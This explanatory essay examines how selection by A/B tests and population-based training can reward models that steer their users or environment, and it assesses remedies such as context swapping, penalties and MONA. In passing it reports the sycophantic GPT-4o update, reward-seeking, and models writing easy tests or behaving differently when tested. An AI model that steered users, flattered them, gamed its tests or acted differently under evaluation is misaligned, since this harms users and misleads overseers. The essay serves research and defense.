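The gain from steering depends on how much a company can change its users. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner discuss performative power, the largest average change in users' data that any of the company's available actions could cause. A company with no performative power can improve only by learning. In a simple economic model, a monopoly has the most power, personalized predictions increase it, and two companies with interchangeable services have none. Selection for changing users should therefore be strongest on platforms that people can't easily leave. Performative power sets only an upper limit, so a company that could change its users a lot might still gain little by doing so.

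### Models that inherit their predecessors' users

In the original theory, deploying the same model always produces the same data, regardless of which models were deployed before it. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) drops this assumption because a population may still be reacting to earlier models and different groups adapt at different speeds. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) lets the data depend in any way on the entire history of deployed models.

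In the example above, suppose the variance moves only a tenth of the way each week toward the level the current model would eventually produce. The table shows the loss of the steering model (θ = 0.5) when it starts with unaltered data, and the loss of an ordinary model (θ = 0) that replaces it years later.

| Weeks since deployment | Steering model, from unaltered data | Ordinary model, after the steering model |
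|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 1.08 | 0.67 |
| 7 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| 26 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

An ordinary model on unaltered data has a loss of 1, so the steering model loses any trial shorter than seven weeks and wins longer ones. When the ordinary model replaces it, the data are still easier, and for six weeks the ordinary model's loss is below the steering model's long-run 0.75. An engineer who compared the months before and after the switch would credit the new model with an improvement that its predecessor caused. Over the next half year the new model's loss climbs back toward 1, and the same engineer might conclude that the model was deteriorating.

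This kind of inheritance also weakens selection inside a company. By Lehmann's reasoning, a model gains from changing its environment if its descendants benefit and its rivals don't. But a company's next model inherits the users whether or not it descends from the model that changed them. Rival companies have partly separate users, so competition between them could favor products that change people. However, there are few companies, many people use several products, and successful features soon spread between companies.

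A model's audience can also become easier to predict without any selection between models. *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025) studies populations in which the mix of user groups depends on how accurate the model is for each group, and treats this as a special case of the theory with memory. Suppose each group of readers grows or shrinks in proportion to the model's accuracy for it. A recommender that is 90% accurate for one half of its readers and 60% accurate for the other starts with an overall accuracy of 75%. Its accuracy rises to 78% after one round and 81% after two, though it predicts no individual reader any better. An audience that becomes easier to predict is therefore weak evidence that an outer loop has favored steering.

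### What an A/B test can detect

An A/B test randomly assigns users to one of two versions of a product and compares the results. Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start but gives them only partly separate environments. Changes to a person's habits and tastes mostly stay within that person's group, but both groups usually share the same articles, creators and pool of training data. A version can therefore gain from changing its own users, as a recommender with its own site does, but not from changes that help both versions equally.

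The result also depends on what the company measures. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Their standard problem is to predict, from a week of data, how a new ranking algorithm will affect a platform's number of daily users six months later. The recommender that bored its readers into leaving would lose on that measure, because each lost reader would lower its score. Such a test favors versions that bring people back, which they can do by changing people's habits.

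Tests can also mislead when the algorithms share training data, a problem that Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call symbiosis bias in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*. Suppose a new algorithm shows people more untried articles. This lowers clicks by one per user per day, but if everyone used the algorithm, the data it gathers would raise them by four, for a net gain of three. In a test that gives each algorithm half the users and pools their data, the new data add two clicks per user in both groups, so the new algorithm still looks one click worse. If each algorithm trains only on data from its own users, the new one comes out one click ahead.

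Brennan and colleagues simulated 100 users choosing among up to 1,000 items, and in the worst cases the bias exaggerated an algorithm's success almost tenfold. They also examined a real experiment on a large recommender, in which some countries received an algorithm that promoted recently published content. People in the other countries also watched more of this content, especially in countries whose viewing overlapped more with that of the treated countries. Data seem to have leaked from one group to the other, although Brennan and colleagues caution that this before-and-after comparison isn't rigorous. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) analyzes the same bias and notes that completely isolating the two groups is often infeasible.

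Brennan and colleagues argue that an A/B test should include the feedback between each algorithm and its own data, but exclude feedback between the two algorithms. This makes sense if the aim is to predict what will happen after a full launch. But separating the data also lets each algorithm keep the benefit of its effects on its own data, which is when selection favors altering an environment. A more accurate test could therefore also favor steering more strongly.

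Small trials have the opposite weakness and can favor the current algorithm. Creators make what it promotes, and users have adapted to it. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) points out that a better algorithm can lose a trial on a small share of users because creators don't adapt to it and too little data accumulates. The current algorithm thus benefits from having shaped the environment, even if no one selected it for doing so.

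Most tests are also short, typically lasting between three days and three months, according to Sigerson and colleagues. On social media, the effect of a new ranking on daily use takes about a month to reach half its eventual size. If it approaches that size at a steadily slowing rate, a test would detect about 15% of the effect after one week, 28% after two weeks and 88% after three months. A typical two-week test therefore gives little weight to slow changes in people's habits. However, platforms with more than ten million monthly users run at least 10,000 tests a year, and some run over 100,000, so even a weak preference could accumulate.

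Participants in the workshop agreed that short and long tests rarely give opposite results. In an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of cases. This is reassuring for a company that wants to know which version will keep more subscribers, but it doesn't show whether the winning version is a better product or has changed its users, since either kind can stay ahead for months.

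### Do products change their users?

The field evidence bears on three separate claims: that products change their users, that selection rewards products for doing so, and that selection has made products change their users more than they otherwise would. The first claim has the most direct support.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid American users of X to use either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among those who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations.

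Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were already using it. Gauthier and colleagues trace part of this difference to the accounts people follow. After switching to the algorithm, 11.7% of participants followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People who switch the algorithm off keep following the accounts they found through it, so those accounts still appear in their chronological feed. This resembles ecological inheritance, because the chronological feed operates in an environment that the algorithm has altered. An experiment that only switches an algorithm off can therefore find no effect even if the algorithm had one. An earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram switched people to a chronological feed and found no effect on their political attitudes.

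In another case, the lasting change seems to have been in the recommender's data. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that promoted clips of celebrities urging people to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform ranked these clips higher for a randomly chosen group of users. During the campaign week, late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and use remained higher for several weeks afterward.

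Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had shown some people too few celebrity videos to learn that those people liked them. Users' responses to the campaign supplied that information, and the recommender went on showing them related videos. In support, Luo and colleagues find that the mix of videos people saw shifted after the campaign, and that the effect varied with how much celebrity content people had seen before. If this is right, the campaign revealed tastes that people already had. Usage figures alone couldn't distinguish this from a change in tastes, though only a change in tastes would be an effect on the users themselves.

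Some attitudes are harder to change. Gauthier and colleagues report that in the experiment on X, switching the algorithm either on or off did not significantly change people's party identification or their hostility toward the other party. But a company's score depends more on how often people return and what they click, and a product might change those habits without changing their politics.

### Does selection reward products that change their users?

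Selection rewards a model for changing its environment only if the change raises the score the company uses to choose among models. Sigerson and colleagues collected several experiments in which the result reversed when users had more time to respond.

| Change to the product | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time 0.5% lower after three weeks | Watch time higher after three months |
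| Facebook removed several quality signals, including those against clickbait | Impressions about 0.4% higher after one month | Activity lower after two years |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent lower at first | Time spent higher after a year |

An experiment at Microsoft's search engine Bing explains such reversals more clearly. When Bing deliberately showed some people less relevant results, they worked harder to refine their searches, but they gradually lost confidence and came back less often. An early count of searches could have made the worse version look more engaging. Google has also run long experiments on how people learn to notice or ignore advertisements, and found that these learned effects were still growing after many weeks.

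In these cases, what users learned about the product affected its later score. A company would have rejected YouTube's change if it had decided after three weeks, but kept it if it had waited three months. Longer tests therefore reward products for changing their users, but the products rewarded here gave people better reasons to return, so selecting for long-run effects on users isn't always selecting for manipulation. The workshop's participants also warned that published examples overstate how common reversals are, because reversals make more interesting papers.

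Changing users and keeping their attention don't always go together, either. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to alter what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X over about six months around the 2024 US election. Its five ranking algorithms promoted content such as constructive discussion, news from credible sources and posts that appeal to both parties. Taken together, the algorithms reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between participants' ratings of the two parties by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale.

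Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. An outer loop that rewarded time spent would therefore have kept the new rankings on X and rejected them on the other two sites, although the same people were using the same rankings. The difference in time may have come directly from the posts people saw, without any change in their attitudes. The study covered only desktop use by people who kept the extension for at least a week, so a platform that adopted such a ranking for everyone might get different results.

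*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) shows how a company's tests can favor a version of a model that pleases people too much. An update to ChatGPT made GPT-4o much more flattering and more willing to endorse users' doubts and impulses. OpenAI released it on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later. One of several training changes had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and an A/B test suggested that the users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers had said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

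This is good evidence that an A/B test can reward flattery. It is weaker evidence about steering, because users can give a flattering answer an immediate thumbs-up without the product having changed them. The flattery would also have altered the environment if it made users easier to please later, but OpenAI's account includes no measurement of this. The case is therefore closer to reward hacking than to the boring recommender. OpenAI reversed the decision within days because of complaints and its own judgment, so A/B tests aren't the only form of selection on a product.

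### Text that returns as training data

Language models also alter their environment, because people publish what the models write and developers later collect some of that text to train new models. Hardt applies the same theory of retraining to this loop. In the simplest version, a fixed share b of each new model's training text comes from the previous model and the rest from people. After t rounds, only a fraction b^t of the first model's peculiarities remains. If b is 30%, less than 3% remains after three rounds.

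Hardt derives conditions under which the first model's influence disappears, and shows that keeping older generated text changes how quickly this happens. Research that Hardt cites found that repeated training on generated text can make models lose parts of the original distribution, such as rare words or ideas, but that adding or retaining enough human-written text can stabilize training. These results describe how a model's text affects its successors and don't involve any choice between models.

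Selection would require a model's text to help its own successors more than it helps their rivals. Public text is unlikely to do this, because competing developers can collect it too. Conversations on a company's own service are more likely to, since the company can keep them to itself and they may show what its users have come to expect from its earlier models. But the company usually chooses which model to release before anyone has trained a successor on that model's conversations, so making later training easier would not help a model get chosen unless the same behavior also improved its current score.

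### Has selection made products change their users more?

None of the field studies establishes the third claim. Most compare two versions of a product over one period. To support the claim, a study would have to follow a series of versions and find that those that won their tests changed users more than versions chosen another way.

The political effect of X's algorithm is hard to attribute to years of testing for engagement. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research which found that the algorithm already favored right-wing content when Twitter introduced it in 2016. Repeated selection may have strengthened that tendency, weakened it or left it unchanged, and an experiment in 2023 can't distinguish these possibilities.

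Other processes could also lead products to change their users more over time. Designers may try to build habits, and creators learn to make whatever the feed promotes. A recommender trained on clicks may show people more of what they already like and strengthen those tastes as a side effect. The simulated recommender did this even without PBT. Companies also consider more than test results. The workshop's participants described estimated effects as one of several inputs to a decision, alongside judgments about costs and benefits that the tests don't measure.

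Some companies keep a small group of users on an old version for months while everyone else receives each update. These experiments come closest to measuring the combined effect of many rounds of selection, though Sigerson and colleagues leave them out of their review. If people on the current version had changed more than those on the old one, that would show that the accumulated updates affected users. It wouldn't show that the updates won their tests because of that effect. The company may have adopted them because they made the system faster, cheaper or more useful, and they may have changed users only as a side effect.

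## Tests of proposed remedies

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a way to keep an outer loop without rewarding learners for changing their environment. It moves learners between parallel copies of the environment, so that each one leaves its changes behind for another. The method worked on their unit tests but not on the simulated news site.

### How context swapping works

The method trains N learners in N copies of the same environment, or of similar ones. With five learners, it runs as follows.

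1. Each learner acts in its own copy and receives its reward.
2. Every learner moves to the next copy, and the learner in the last copy moves to the first. The copies stay as the learners left them.
3. After T steps, the outer loop ranks the learners and copies the best, as usual. The rotation then continues.

N should be larger than T. If N is 5 and T is 3, a learner that starts in copy 1 has visited only copies 1, 2 and 3 when the outer loop ranks it. If T is 8 instead, the learner returns to copy 1 on the sixth step and may benefit from what it did there on the first.

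This requirement is easy to meet in a small test but could take a lot of computation elsewhere. Even the shortest interval in Jaderberg and colleagues' experiments would require more than 2,000 learners, each with its own copy of the environment, far more than they trained.

### Why defectors come out ahead

In the prisoner's dilemma test, a learner's reward depends on its own action and on the previous action in the same environment. With context swapping, that previous action was another learner's. Suppose a fraction q of the learners cooperate. Any learner then follows a cooperator with probability q, whatever it does itself, and the expected rewards are

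cooperator: q × 0 + (1 − q) × (−1) = q − 1

defector: q × ½ + (1 − q) × (−½) = q − ½.

With swapping, defectors lead by half a point at every value of q. Without it, steady cooperators score 0 and steady defectors score −½, so swapping reverses their ranking. Cooperating still raises the next reward in the same copy of the environment by one point, but a rival now receives that reward.

The prediction test works the same way. A guess just above 0.5 adds 0.25 to a learner's own error, and the quiet step that follows helps whichever learner arrives next. Learners that guess 0 therefore always have the lower expected error.

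Swapping also removes the correlation that misled the Q-learner. When other learners determine the previous action, the Q-learner's records of both actions come from the same mix of circumstances, so defecting appears half a point better.

### Results in the unit tests

The experiments mostly support this reasoning. In both unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behavior under PBT to nearly the level Krueger and colleagues saw without an outer loop. It remained effective when they replaced PBT with the REINFORCE outer loop. With swapping, none of the Q-learners learned to cooperate most of the time, compared with 10 of 30 without it.

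The exception was small populations with short intervals. With ten learners and T = 1, cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time. The derivation above doesn't explain this. By that derivation, small populations should cooperate slightly less, because a cooperator never follows itself. If the order is random, defectors lead by ½ + 1/(N − 1) points, which is 0.61 with ten learners and 0.50 with a thousand.

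A more likely cause is that small populations quickly lose their variety. With ten learners, PBT overwrites two at every step when T = 1, so within a few dozen steps all ten usually descend from one learner. Borghi and colleagues expect the same in their model of PBT, where the population concentrates fast if only a few learners are fit enough to copy. Once the learners are nearly identical, PBT has few defectors to copy over cooperators. If the surviving lineage happens to cooperate, only the inner loop can correct it, and that loop corrects steady cooperators slowly.

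The fixed order of the rotation may also contribute, because each learner always takes over the copy that the same neighbor has just left. Suppose a rotation of ten has five cooperators in a row, followed by five defectors. Four cooperators follow a cooperator and score 0, and one follows a defector and scores −1. One defector follows a cooperator and scores ½, and the other four follow defectors and score −½. Cooperators now average −0.2 and defectors −0.3, although the formula gives −0.5 and 0. PBT would copy from the defector at ½ and a cooperator at 0, and overwrite the cooperator at −1 and a defector at −½. On average, this leaves the number of cooperators unchanged.

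PBT isn't designed to place copies next to their source, so groups of neighboring copies would form only by chance, which happens more easily in small populations. Shuffling the learners into a new random order at every step would break up these groups.

### Why it failed in the recommender

On the simulated news site, swapping had no significant effect on how fast or how far the audience changed under PBT. It mainly slowed learning when PBT was off. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable for this environment because the copies diverge over time, and the best behavior in one may not be the best in another.

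This is a reasonable account of the slower learning. Suppose gardeners on one site have come to click on articles about roses 80% of the time and vegetables 20%, while on another site the figures are reversed. A recommender that stays on either site can reach 80% accuracy, but one that alternates between the sites can't distinguish them, so it will be right about half the time whatever it predicts.

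However, this applies only to changes in users' interests. The recommender knows which type of user has arrived, so a different mix of users doesn't change the best prediction for any of them. In these experiments, the mix of users also changed faster than their interests. If the conflict between copies were the only problem, swapping should have caused little trouble while the sites differed mainly in who visited them.

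The explanation also does not account for why, under PBT, the audience changed as fast with swapping as without it. With 20 learners and an interval of ten steps, the experiment met the requirement that N exceed T. Every recommender visited every site once in 20 steps, so none could be the only one to benefit from an audience it had made easier. If PBT had sped up the changes by rewarding recommenders for the audiences they created, swapping should have slowed them.

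Much of the extra change may have been a side effect of better prediction, which would occur with or without swapping. PBT may also have selected recommenders suited to the changed audiences, as selection favors allele A in the two-locus model after E has altered the environment. Neither explanation requires a recommender to benefit more than its rivals from the changes it causes, so the remedy's failure also weakens the case that PBT was selecting for changes to the audience.

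To separate these explanations, one could fix users' interests and let only the mix of users change. The copies' best predictions would then not conflict. If swapping still made no difference to how fast the audience changed under PBT, such a conflict couldn't be the reason.

### Staying longer than one step

In the unit tests, learners could move after every step. But a game, a conversation or a software task may take thousands of steps, and moving learners partway through could prevent them from finishing. A learner that stays for several steps keeps some of the benefit of its own changes.

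In the prisoner's dilemma test, a learner that stays for s steps receives the benefit of every cooperative action it takes except the last. A steady cooperator's average advantage over a steady defector is (s − 1)/s − ½ per step.

| Steps before each move | Average advantage of cooperating |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 0 |
| 3 | +0.17 |
| 10 | +0.40 |

A stay of three steps is already long enough for cooperation to be beneficial. The same problem seems to arise outside such artificial games, since Callahan and colleagues' bacteria evolved to alter their medium despite frequent resets. For the remedy to work, the time between moves has to be short compared with the time a change takes to produce a benefit, and an engineer may not know how long that is.

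### Changes that last or spread

A change to the environment may still be there when the learner that made it returns. Suppose five learners rotate through five copies of the environment, and one of them gives up half a point to make a copy easier. The benefit shrinks by 10% at each step, so the next four learners to use that copy gain 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73 points. The learner that made the change then returns and gains 0.66 points, which is more than it gave up.

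The learner that made the change has recovered its half point, but every rival has gained more. PBT compares learners with one another, so it would still select against the change. An outer loop that adds up each learner's rewards over more than five steps would count a gain of 0.16 and favor the change. Having more copies than steps in an interval therefore matters most for outer loops that reward total gains regardless of rank. A fixed rotation also has a weakness, because a benefit that appears exactly five steps later goes only to the learner that caused it. Random shuffling would prevent this too.

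Krueger and colleagues assume that the copies don't influence one another, but real users may see the same articles and talk to people using other copies of a site. If a change spreads evenly to every copy, no learner gains an advantage over the others. The danger comes from changes that travel with the learner. A software agent might keep notes or saved files when it moves, much as Houpt and colleagues' bacteria carried viral genes into fresh medium. In the prisoner's dilemma test with many learners, a learner would gain by cooperating if slightly more than half of the benefit followed it to the next copy.

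### Populations of near-identical learners

Context swapping prevents learners from outscoring others in the same population by improving their own environments, but it doesn't prevent one population from outscoring another this way. Suppose an engineer runs PBT twice, with swapping in both runs, and one population happens to cooperate while the other defects. Every learner in the first scores 0 and every learner in the second scores −½. An engineer who keeps the higher-scoring population will choose the cooperators, because each of them benefits from changes that its near-copies made.

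Q-learners could have a similar problem without an outer loop. If only two of them swap places, each one's reward depends on what the other did last. Banchio and Mantegazza studied nearly the same game and found that two Q-learners can keep cooperating because their estimates rise and fall together. The Q-learners in the swapping experiment didn't keep cooperating, but that result may not hold for very small groups, or for learners that start as copies and change in step.

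### When swapping encourages damage

Lehmann notes that under full mixing, selection favors whatever raises an individual's own output, regardless of its effect on later generations. Context swapping creates this situation on purpose, so it removes both the reward for improving an environment and the penalty for spoiling one.

Suppose a recommender gains one point of accuracy today by showing misleading headlines, which then reduce the accuracy of whichever recommender serves that site by three points in total over the following weeks. A recommender that stays on the site loses two points overall, so an outer loop that scores it for long enough will reject it. If 20 recommenders rotate through 20 sites, each later loses about 0.15 points, including the one that showed the headlines. That recommender keeps its one-point lead over the others, so PBT copies it until every site has misleading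 headlines.

The unit tests can't reveal this problem because they define defection as the right answer. In the prisoner's dilemma test, successful swapping lowers the population's average reward from 0 to −½. An engineer would want that outcome only when the changes that raise the score are unwelcome.

### Deployments with only one world

A company has only one set of customers, so it can't rotate its products through parallel copies of them. It could approximate context swapping by randomly reassigning users between two versions of a product every day. Each version would then get the same mix of users, including those whose habits the other version had changed, so neither could gain an advantage over the other by changing its users.

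Reassigning users during a test would prevent it from measuring effects that build up in them over time, including good ones. If Bing had reassigned people every day in its experiment with less relevant results, users' loss of confidence would have hurt the results for both versions, and the worse one could have looked better for longer.

Even this approximation is unavailable for a language model whose text enters public training data, because all developers collect text from the same internet. But sharing that text reduces each model's private benefit from changing it.

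### Does varied training favor seeking reward?

Rotating learners through different environments also makes their training more varied. That should weaken habits that help in only one environment, but it may strengthen strategies that work in all of them.

Researchers have begun to measure such effects with tools from evolutionary biology. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which relates the change in an average trait to the covariance between that trait and reproductive success. In reinforcement learning, reward takes the place of reproductive success. If half of a model's answers have some trait and earn an average reward of 0.6, while the rest average 0.4, reinforcing answers in proportion to their reward raises the trait's share from 50% to 60%.

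A trait can spread even if it doesn't cause the reward. In one experiment, researchers trained a small artificial policy with GRPO, an algorithm that reinforces answers according to how they compare with other answers to the same prompt. The reward depended only on the quality of each action and stayed the same throughout, while the researchers varied the trait's initial frequency and its correlation with quality. The trait spread when this correlation was positive and declined when it was negative, and the Price equation tracked the changes very well.

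A correlation that exists in only one environment has less influence on training as the environments become more varied. Suppose a local habit raises the reward by 0.20 in one environment and does nothing elsewhere, while a general strategy raises it by 0.05 everywhere. Training in the first environment alone favors the habit. If the same amount of training is split evenly across ten environments, the habit's average advantage falls to 0.02, so training favors the general strategy.

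*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) develops a framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The paper is from Apollo Research, with coauthors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Arguments about why traits spread have so far been mostly qualitative, and the researchers want to use these measurements to test them.

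One such argument, in *Physics of RL*, is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. A reward-seeking model works out what its grader rewards and does that. This hypothesis rests on a toy mathematical model of training, in which a model can succeed in each environment either through a skill specific to that environment or by reasoning about the reward. With one environment, reward-seeking dominates if it starts out more effective or improves fast enough to catch up. With many environments, practicing reward-seeking in one also improves it in the others. Enough variety can then make it dominant even if it is rare at first, provided that it gives an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as the specific skills do.

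The model's author calls several of its assumptions unrealistic. One is that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help a model that does think about reward. The author proposes testing the assumptions on small language models in which researchers can control how useful and how common reward-seeking is at the start. A commenter also points out that general usefulness doesn't distinguish reward-seeking from harmless skills such as arithmetic, which also helps in many environments.

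The evidence that reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers is mixed. Højmark and colleagues found that later versions of o3 sided more with their grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) tried to replicate this with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. This result shows that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers isn't always enough to produce a reward-seeker. It doesn't test the prediction about variety, because the two models differ in much besides how varied their training was.

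Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that would all do as well as possible in training, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. It suggests that some techniques, such as inoculation prompting, can help well-behaved models do almost as well as models with these motivations. In inoculation prompting, developers ask for the unwanted behavior during training so that the model doesn't learn it as a general habit.

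These arguments matter more when the copies diverge or the engineer deliberately uses different environments than in the simplest form of context swapping, where the copies start out identical and add no variety. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* argues that learners trained across many environments aren't clearly safer. Such learners would still be under pressure to gather resources and preserve themselves, and some might behave well in test environments and differently elsewhere. A remedy that teaches a learner to recognize which copy it is in could therefore make its test results less informative. The essay also suggests that it might help to design environments so that their shared incentives reward good traits.

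### Changing the score instead of moving the learner

The other proposals mostly change what the outer loop measures. In the earlier example, the better predictor has 78% accuracy on the original 100 readers, while the boring recommender drives 25 of them away and reaches 80% on the rest, so which one wins depends on the scoring rule.

| Scoring rule | Better predictor | Boring recommender |
|---|---|---|
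| Accuracy on each recommender's current readers | 78 | 80 |
| Accuracy on a fresh copy of the original readers | 78 | 75 |
| Current accuracy, minus 0.1 points per reader driven away | 78 | 77.5 |
| Estimated accuracy if nobody had been driven away | 78 | 75 |

The second rule is to test learners in a fresh or frozen environment. Unlike context swapping, it lets learners stay where they are during training, because the outer loop chooses which ones to copy based only on their test results. It also works against specialists that predict regular readers well but have become worse for the original audience. Chen and colleagues used a fixed test for their puzzle-solving model, but no outer loop chose between models, so their experiment doesn't show how well a fixed test restrains an outer loop.

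A fresh test doesn't protect against changes that benefit a system during the test itself. It also needs an environment that engineers can restore, such as a puzzle or simulator. A company can't return its users to how they were a year ago. It can save records of their past behavior, but these don't show how people would have responded to articles they never saw. The records also become outdated as people change for reasons unrelated to the recommender.

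Krueger and colleagues note that engineers already hide incentives in similar ways, such as by training offline on stored data or keeping the test set from the learner. They think this may be brittle, because engineers may not realize what is hiding the incentive. For example, a team that trains recommenders on old records might begin refreshing those records every week from each recommender's own site. The accuracy measure would be the same, but recommenders could now score higher by changing their readers.

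### Selecting less often or copying less

An engineer can also weaken the outer loop by running it less often. Longer intervals made failures less common in the unit tests, but they can make failures more common when the benefits of changing the environment come slowly, as in the earlier comparison of intervals from 10 to 1,000 steps.

Another option is to copy fewer learners each time. In a population of 20, suppose one learner and its descendants always rank first. If PBT replaces the bottom four with copies of learners picked at random from the top four, that learner's descendants take over in about six rounds. If it replaces only the last with a copy of the first, they take over in 19. In the model of Borghi and colleagues, a parameter for this selection pressure sets how sharply differences in score affect the outcome. Lowering the pressure gives more time to notice a problem, but it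 also slows the spread of useful improvements.

Copying settings without weights prevents an outer loop from spreading habits that a learner picked up by chance. In the unit tests, PBT tuned only the learning rate. If it had copied only the learning rate and restarted each learner with random parameters, it could have kept cooperators only by favoring low rates, which delay the move toward defection. Krueger and colleagues didn't test this. In Jaderberg and colleagues' games, copying both settings and weights worked best, so copying only settings probably reduces performance. It also offers little protection if the settings include instructions or a reward function.

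### Penalties and path-specific objectives

The third rule in the table penalizes change. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) use records of past behavior to model how users' preferences change. They then penalize a recommender for shifts outside a range its designers consider safe, such as the range of changes users would undergo without its interference. In simulations, recommenders trained this way avoided manipulation and still kept users engaged.

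The size of the penalty determines which recommender wins. At 0.1 points per lost reader, the better predictor wins by half a point, but at 0.05 the boring recommender wins with a score of 78.75. Someone must also decide which changes to penalize. If the penalty covers lost readers but ignores changes in taste, selection can favor recommenders that change tastes. If it covers every change, the recommender gains an incentive to keep people as they are, even when they would have changed their minds for good reasons.

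Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) avoid that incentive in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* by rewarding an action only for effects that don't pass through a part of the world designers have marked as delicate, such as users' preferences. The last rule in the table applies this idea to the readership, so the boring recommender gets no credit for the easier audience and no extra credit for keeping readers. In the example, this rule gives the same scores as a fresh test. It doesn't require the original readers to come back, but it needs a causal model to estimate how they would have behaved. A mistake in that model could give the recommender credit for the changes the rule was supposed to exclude.

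Both methods were designed for the objective on which a learner trains. An outer loop ranks learners by a separate score, and an engineer may use accuracy alone for it. The learners that score highest then spread, including any that training has failed to make respect the penalty. PBT could even remove the penalty if the penalty's weight is one of the settings it perturbs and learners with a lower weight are more accurate, because it would keep copying lower weights. The engineer would have to fix the weight and also include the penalty in the ranking.

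### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

*MONA* (2025), by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, rewards each action immediately and adds an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer approves of, because training never rewards an action for its eventual outcome.

In one experiment in *MONA*, a language model writes tests for a piece of code and then writes code that has to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning can reward the model for writing easy tests, because they make its next step easier. MONA doesn't count later success toward the reward for writing the tests, so the model has to write tests that the overseer considers good. This removes the incentive to prepare an easier environment without moving the model to a different one. The drawbacks are that the overseer has to judge every step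 and that the model can't discover good strategies whose value the overseer doesn't recognize.

These experiments trained each agent without an outer loop that copied the best. The effect of adding one is worth checking, because the learners in the unit tests were also short-sighted until PBT began ranking them. If an engineer trains ten models with *MONA* and keeps the one whose code most often passes the model's own tests, a model that happens to write easier tests will tend to win, even though its training never rewarded it for doing so. Ranking the models by the overseer's approval, or by how their code performs on tests they didn't write, would avoid rewarding easier tests.
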